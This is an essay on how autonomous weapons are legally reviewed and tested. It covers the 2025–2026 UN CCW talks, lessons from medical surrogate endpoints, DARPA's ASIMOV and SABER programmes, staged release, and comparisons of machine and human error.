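Sanders and Copeland (2020) argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a properly conducted review can stop a state from using an inherently unlawful autonomous weapon, or restrict a weapon to circumstances where it complies with the law predictably and reliably. They wrote about the usefulness of reviews again in a 2022 journal article with Rain Liivoja. Ford also considers existing law sufficient for most autonomous weapons. On this view, a drone that can't recognise surrender should fail its review or be approved only for uses where that doesn't matter, and this requires no new treaty.

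Sanders and Copeland say that few states conduct reviews and that there are no standard methods. A rigorous review of the drone's error rate might need thousands of independent encounters with civilian vehicles, and real programmes seldom run nearly that many. Reviewers can refuse approval when they lack the evidence, but there seems to be no public example of a state rejecting or restricting an autonomous weapon for this reason.

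The campaign group Article 36 (2016) argued that national reviews were insufficient for autonomous weapons, though it welcomed efforts to improve them and get more states to conduct them. Elsewhere the group calls for a specific legal duty to ensure human control. It thinks reviews can't evaluate new weapons effectively without one. This is reasonable, because reviewers can only apply existing rules. If no rule specifies how much control a commander must have, two competent reviewers could read the same test report and disagree about whether the weapon passes.

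In its March statement, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations could only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems would behave, and that more complex ones "could not reliably be tested in this way". Determinism is the wrong criterion, because a typical image classifier is deterministic once trained, always giving the same answer for the same picture, yet can fail badly in new scenes. The difficulty comes from how many situations a weapon may encounter and how much they differ from those in the trial. The group is right on that point, which applies to live trials as well as simulations.

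The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch both want new international rules. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allowing the others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC 2026). These rules would also make reviews easier. Trials can hardly show that a weapon can tell a fighter from an armed farmer, and reviewers would no longer need that evidence. They would instead need evidence that the weapon doesn't select people as targets at all, which is much simpler to test.

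New rules wouldn't remove the need for trials, though. Even if a treaty allowed attacks on tanks, someone would still have to find out whether a particular drone confuses them with ambulances. The case for new rules is strongest for attacks on people and in places full of civilians, where trials predict a weapon's behaviour least well. For a weapon that attacks warships far from other traffic, a good review under existing law might be enough.

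### The UN talks of 2025 and 2026

States have argued over these questions in a United Nations expert group since 2017. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, more than 70 states supported this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

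The December 2025 draft asks states to make sure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities and limits, partly through testing that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Delegates debated the word "realistic" during their last session in 2026. Australia and Mexico wanted to keep or restore it. Ukraine's delegate said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. No simulation can do that fully, but this standard would at least rule out approving a drone for use in towns based on tests in an empty desert. The Red Cross had proposed referring to how representative the tests are, which is closer to what a tester could measure.

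Two other changes weakened the text's requirements. The new draft required only that people can understand a weapon, because the chair said it is difficult to ensure that they do. The difference matters because the Patriot tests before 2003 showed the system's identification errors clearly enough for anyone who read the results to understand them, but the crews' training didn't include this information. The chair's draft also dropped the requirement that systems be explainable, which Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted. According to a third United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University objected that the standard set by "adequately reliable" was unclear.

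The wording on reviews seems to have become firmer. The December draft used "should", but on the last day Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the paragraph on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It also said the report shouldn't require anyone to share source code or training data (United Nations transcript). If other states read the text the same way, "must" adds little for states with no duty to review weapons, and buyers will still have to negotiate for the data they need.

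The group's broad characterization of autonomous weapons could affect legal reviews more than its paragraph about reviews. Sensors and software count as part of an autonomous weapon if they work together with a weapon and the whole combination can find, choose and attack a target by itself. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that attacks it may change from one engagement to the next. Sensors and analysis programs that aren't weapons might then need an Article 36 review because they may contribute to an attack. Sari finds it unclear whether the delegates intended this.

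A network with ten sensors, four analysis programs and six weapons can form 240 chains of one sensor, one program and one weapon. Testing each part separately would take far fewer tests than testing every chain, but it could miss errors that arise when the parts are combined, such as when a program trained on pictures from one camera receives pictures from another.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Most states had favoured a legally binding agreement, but others, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said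 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to keep control. Austria had warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch called the November outcome disappointing.

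## What would make surrogate trials better evidence?

Whatever instrument states agree on, reviewers will still have to judge weapons by how they perform in trials. Medical researchers have a similar problem. It can take years to find out whether a drug keeps patients alive, so they often measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this a surrogate endpoint, and they have a test for whether to trust it.

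### How medicine validates a surrogate

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many skipped heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs stopped the skipped beats, so doctors assumed the drugs would save lives and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recounts that many of them thought a trial would be unethical, because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked. Sceptics ran one anyway, with more than 2,000 patients, and those who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo.

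The skipped beats identified patients at risk, but suppressing the beats didn't make those patients safer. Researchers therefore distinguish two links between a surrogate and survival, and a surrogate needs both. The patient-level link is that people with a better surrogate result live longer. The trial-level link, which was missing for the heart drugs, is that treatments that improve the surrogate also lengthen lives by a predictable amount.

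To check the second link, researchers collect past trials that measured both the surrogate and survival, and plot each drug's effect on one against its effect on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict how the next drug will affect survival.

Many surrogates predict outcomes poorly. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite a review of cancer trials in which 52 percent of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with effects on survival, which leaves at least half of the variation unexplained. Only 23 percent reached 0.85. Manyara and colleagues also warn that a surrogate that works for one disease or treatment may fail for another.

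Medical researchers don't always apply their field's own test for surrogates. The US drug regulator, the FDA, keeps a list of surrogates that drug companies may use. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) describes a study of 37 of them, all for non-cancer chronic diseases. For 22, the researchers found no published analysis that pooled trials to check whether the surrogate was linked to patients' health.

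### Do better range scores mean better weapons?

The equivalent question for weapons is whether systems that do better on the range also do better in the field. The V-BAT drone passed a hard jamming test and then worked in Ukraine, but one system can't show whether range and field performance are related. With eight weapons, a measured correlation of 0.7 between range and field scores would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from zero to 0.94. With 30 weapons, the same measurement would mean the true correlation was probably between 0.45 and 0.85.

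An army could get more data points by treating each software update as a separate trial. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to commercial software and examines whether changes that raise a test score also improve results with real users. Across 183 changes from the website Upworthy, the link was so weak that the method would not have approved any of them on test scores alone. A weapons update could fail as the heart drugs did, by raising a drone's score against inflatable tanks while making it dive on more decoys in war.

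No military seems to have published a comparison of trial results and combat performance for autonomous weapons. Few such weapons have been used in combat, armies keep the results secret, and engineers often change the software between the trial and combat. Armies also field only the weapons that pass, so nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have done worse. If every fielded drone scored between 90 and 95 percent, the scores might appear unrelated to combat performance even if the test were good.

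Poor combat records have the same effect. In Schultzberg's worked example, noise makes up a fifth of the variation in test scores and half of the variation in real results, so a test that really explains 60 percent of the variation in results appears to explain only 24 percent. Analysts can correct for noise if they know how large it is, but for combat reports they usually don't know.

The Pentagon could collect some of this data. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition. If units recorded how each model performed, analysts could compare the results with the competition scores, whether or not the drones choose their own targets. The Pentagon would also have to buy a few drones from the losers to learn how those perform.

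### Writing down the argument

Until such data exist, testers can at least use an assurance case to set out their assumptions, with evidence for each claim. For the armour-hunting drone, the main claim might be that it attacks at most one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it inspects over open ground in daylight. That depends on at least three smaller claims: that its recognition software is accurate enough, that it stays over open ground, and that the drones in the field run the version that testers examined. Testers can easily forget to check the third, although the check is simple. If they have 95 percent confidence in each of the three claims, their confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85 percent.

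Writing an assurance case mainly takes time from people who understand both the weapon and the statistics. Its main weakness is that the people writing it usually want the weapon approved. Britain had a written safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assurance case is therefore worth much more if someone outside the project is paid to look for flaws in it, though it still can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected.

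### ASIMOV and the bystander problem

Claims about ethics are among the hardest to find evidence for. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme, which aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. All the demonstrations are virtual, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

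Kitware (2024), a software company that leads one of the seven teams, announced a $3.9 million contract. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that almost certainly comes from this work, since DARPA paid for it and the team is nearly the same. A simulated quadcopter searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 settings with different numbers of civilians at different distances. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it was bad at holding back from marking targets when civilians were close by. The researchers concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be.

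This result is useful because a trial that scored only recognition and mission success would have passed the drone, which recognised the bystanders well enough but didn't take them into account.

A drone's score can rise when it fails a check, which can mislead buyers who read only the score. Each check has a difficulty rating, and a drone's score for a run is the rating of the easiest check it passed. A drone that passes two checks rated 30 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easier one but passes the harder one, its score rises to 80, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 50 percent.

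The difficulty ratings can mislead too. A setting's easiest feature determines its rating, so in one of the team's examples a flight through thick fog would rate as easy if there was no rain. Some of the "easy" settings in which the drone ignored bystanders may therefore have been hard in other ways. Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of expert labour (this drone needed 135 measurements) and can't test physical parts such as a kill switch. Nobody has yet shown that a drone with a better score behaves better around real people.

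### Approval only for tested conditions

A legal review can limit a weapon to the conditions that trials covered, but a written limit is easy to ignore in battle. Engineers can build some limits into the weapon, so that a drone won't arm after dark, outside an approved area or with the wrong software version. But a limit to areas without civilians is needed mainly because the drone can't reliably tell whether civilians are present, so a commander has to check that with other evidence.

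A weapon locked to its approved conditions sometimes won't work when soldiers need it. Troops under attack outside those conditions, at dusk for example, will want to override the lock. An army that allows this should record each override, since frequent overrides would show that the approved conditions don't match those of the war. The lock also can't cover a condition that nobody thought to list, such as a new kind of decoy.

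### Red teams and SABER

Opposing forces in exercises lack the time, access and freedom of a real enemy, and DARPA's SABER programme tries to provide some of these. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the software. SABER is setting up a red team to attack autonomous vehicles in realistic surroundings.

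SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes nine months of exercises against ground vehicles, then nine months against drones. The red team can target the sensors, training data, data links and surroundings as well as the recognition model. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each exercise lasts at least seven days, and the team gets different levels of access to the systems. Comparing results across those levels could show how much an enemy would gain by capturing a drone with readable software.

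Outsiders can find no published results from SABER's exercises. DARPA has to approve any publication, and people need a secret clearance to take part. The work may also be at an early stage, because Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year, $4 million share only in May. It makes sense to keep ways of defeating American vehicles secret, but DARPA could publish how many attacks the team tried and what share worked without describing any of them.

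An army could add a reward for each new kind of failure the test team finds. It would have to define "new" carefully, or the team might submit many slight variations of the same camouflage net.

Two red teams working separately can also estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the weaknesses on the first team's list, so it probably found about a quarter of all of them, which makes about 60 in total. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first, and it leaves out attacks that an enemy has yet to invent.

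### Flying without permission to fire

Testers could make trials more realistic by sending the weapon to war unarmed. A drone would fly over the front, choose targets as it would in an attack and record each choice, and analysts would later work out what the objects were. This would test the weapon against the enemy's real disguises and among the area's real residents. It is also the easiest way to get scores from the field to compare with those from the test range, because a drone can inspect thousands of vehicles without hurting anyone.

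Analysts have to check the vehicles the drone ignored as well as those it would have attacked. Suppose it inspects 5,000 vehicles and would have attacked 50. The analysts check all 50, plus a random 500 of the other 4,950. If none of the 500 is an enemy tank, up to 0.6 percent of the ignored vehicles, or about 30, could still be enemy tanks. At ten minutes a vehicle, the checking takes around 90 hours.

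Ten minutes is often not enough, though, and sometimes nobody can find out who was in a lorry. The method also tests only the decision to attack, so it can't show whether the drone would have broken off its dive for a child or hit a block of flats on the way down. And an enemy has little reason to adapt to a drone that never attacks, so the scores may fall once the drone starts attacking.

### Releasing a weapon in stages

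At some point an army has to let the weapon fire. It can start with a few units in the easiest approved conditions, investigate the strikes, and expand the weapon's use only if the results remain satisfactory. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes post-acceptance testing among its methods, so testing can continue after the army takes delivery.

Staged release limits harm only if someone notices the mistakes. If 5 percent of a drone's strikes hit the wrong target, and investigators recognise every mistake, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one within about 60 strikes. By then the drone will have hit about three wrong targets. If they recognise only one mistake in three, they need about 180 strikes, and the drone will have hit about nine. Investigators therefore need access to strike sites, or at least good video, and reports from residents and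 aid groups as well as from soldiers, who will report fewer mistakes if they fear blame for reporting them.

Monitoring has to continue even while test scores look good. Schultzberg points out that once a company releases changes on test scores alone, it stops collecting the data it would need to find out that the scores no longer predict anything. To avoid this, an army could audit a random sample of flights after each approved update, taking away the drones' permission to fire and having analysts score their choices.

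If the scores stop predicting results, the army should stop using the test as well as fix the weapon. The FDA stops accepting a surrogate for accelerated approval if follow-up trials fail to show the expected benefit, according to its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. By that standard, the dud rates found in Lebanon cast doubt on the range test that had made the M85 look reliable, and on any other submunition that had passed a similar test.

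### The comparison with soldiers

Armies don't demand this much evidence about human soldiers. Recruits train with lasers, soap rounds and mannequins before going to war, and no army seems to have published proof that those who do well in exercises attack fewer civilians. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why the standard should be higher for machines.

Exercises need to establish less about a recruit than trials do about software, because an adult has spent some twenty years around other people and knows what fear, illness and giving up look like, even if no instructor ever staged a surrender. Software may have learned only what was in its training data. This is a reason to expect people to do better than software in unfamiliar scenes, and testers can check whether they do.

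In a paired trial, people and machines judge the same scenes with the same information and time. These are made-up results for 400 scenes:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 350 | 12 |
| **Person wrong** | 28 | 10 |

The person is wrong in 38 scenes (9.5 percent) and the machine in 22 (5.5 percent). Only the 40 scenes where one was right and the other wrong help to show which is better. The machine was right in 28 of these and the person in 12. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. Pairing the results also lets us estimate how much a person checking the machine could reduce its errors. An operator who always trusted the machine would leave the error rate at 5.5 percent, while one who settled every disagreement correctly would, at best, cut it to 2.5 percent.

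The totals can still mislead. If nine of the machine's 12 separate errors were attacks on people surrendering, few commanders would judge it better than the person. Testing the person in a calm room also probably overstates how well they would do under fire. The Department of Defense already lists human performance standards among its methods for evaluating autonomous systems. When the Pentagon compared Maven with human analysts, the analysts did better, at least against the version tested by 2024.

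A machine that makes fewer errors than a soldier can still be more dangerous, because every copy may make the same error. Suppose hospitals start marking their ambulances in a new way, and 1,000 soldiers each meet one. If each soldier has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking, they will attack about ten ambulances. Now suppose 1,000 drones meet the ambulances instead, all running the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that this software misreads the new marking as a military one. The average is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that the drones attack none and a 1 percent chance that they attack all 1,000. Soldiers would also hear about the first few mistakes over the radio, whereas drones launched together might finish before anyone noticed.

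People's errors are also correlated, because soldiers share training, rumours and orders. Engineers can correct every drone with one update, which nobody can do with an infantry division. So the objection doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, but it does mean that equal scores in a paired trial don't imply equal risk. It also strengthens the case for staged release. If only 20 drones carry a new version at first, a shared error can cause at most 20 wrong attacks before the army can review the results.

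### Speed and rigour in wartime

These improvements take time, and an army at war can object that its soldiers die while testers collect data. The opposite objection is that an untested weapon also kills people. In this made-up example, the weapon would save two soldiers a day, and a serious flaw would kill 300 civilians before anyone fixed it.

| Days of testing | Soldiers lost to the delay | Chance that a flaw remains | Expected civilian deaths | Total |
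|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 20 | 15% | 45 | 65 |
| 30 | 60 | 8% | 24 | 84 |
| 90 | 180 | 5% | 15 | 195 |

Both objections are right here, because ten days of testing is better than none and 90 days is worse than none. If the weapon would save only one soldier every five days, 30 days becomes the best of the four options, so an army under less pressure should test for longer. Many people would refuse to add up the last column, because civilians haven't accepted the risks that soldiers have.

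I think the weakest figure in the table is the two soldiers a day.

The claim that delaying a weapon would cost lives depends on how well the weapon works, which the trials are supposed to establish. The doctors who opposed testing the heart drugs also believed that a delay would cost lives, but the drugs didn't have the benefit they assumed. A weapon may have a real benefit, as many drugs that lower blood pressure do, but an army can't know that before testing it.

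Some of the delay is avoidable. CNAS recommends adapting test safety rules to autonomous systems, because a failure puts fewer lives at risk when nobody is on board. The most useful checks are often quick. Flying past local vehicles, feeding the drone false satellite signals near a boundary and giving a red team a week with the software could all fit into the ten days. Armies can gather the slower evidence while an operator still approves each strike. That compromise doesn't work where jamming cuts the link to the operator, which is where armies most want autonomy. There, they would have to choose between waiting and using the weapon only where they have good evidence that no civilians are present.
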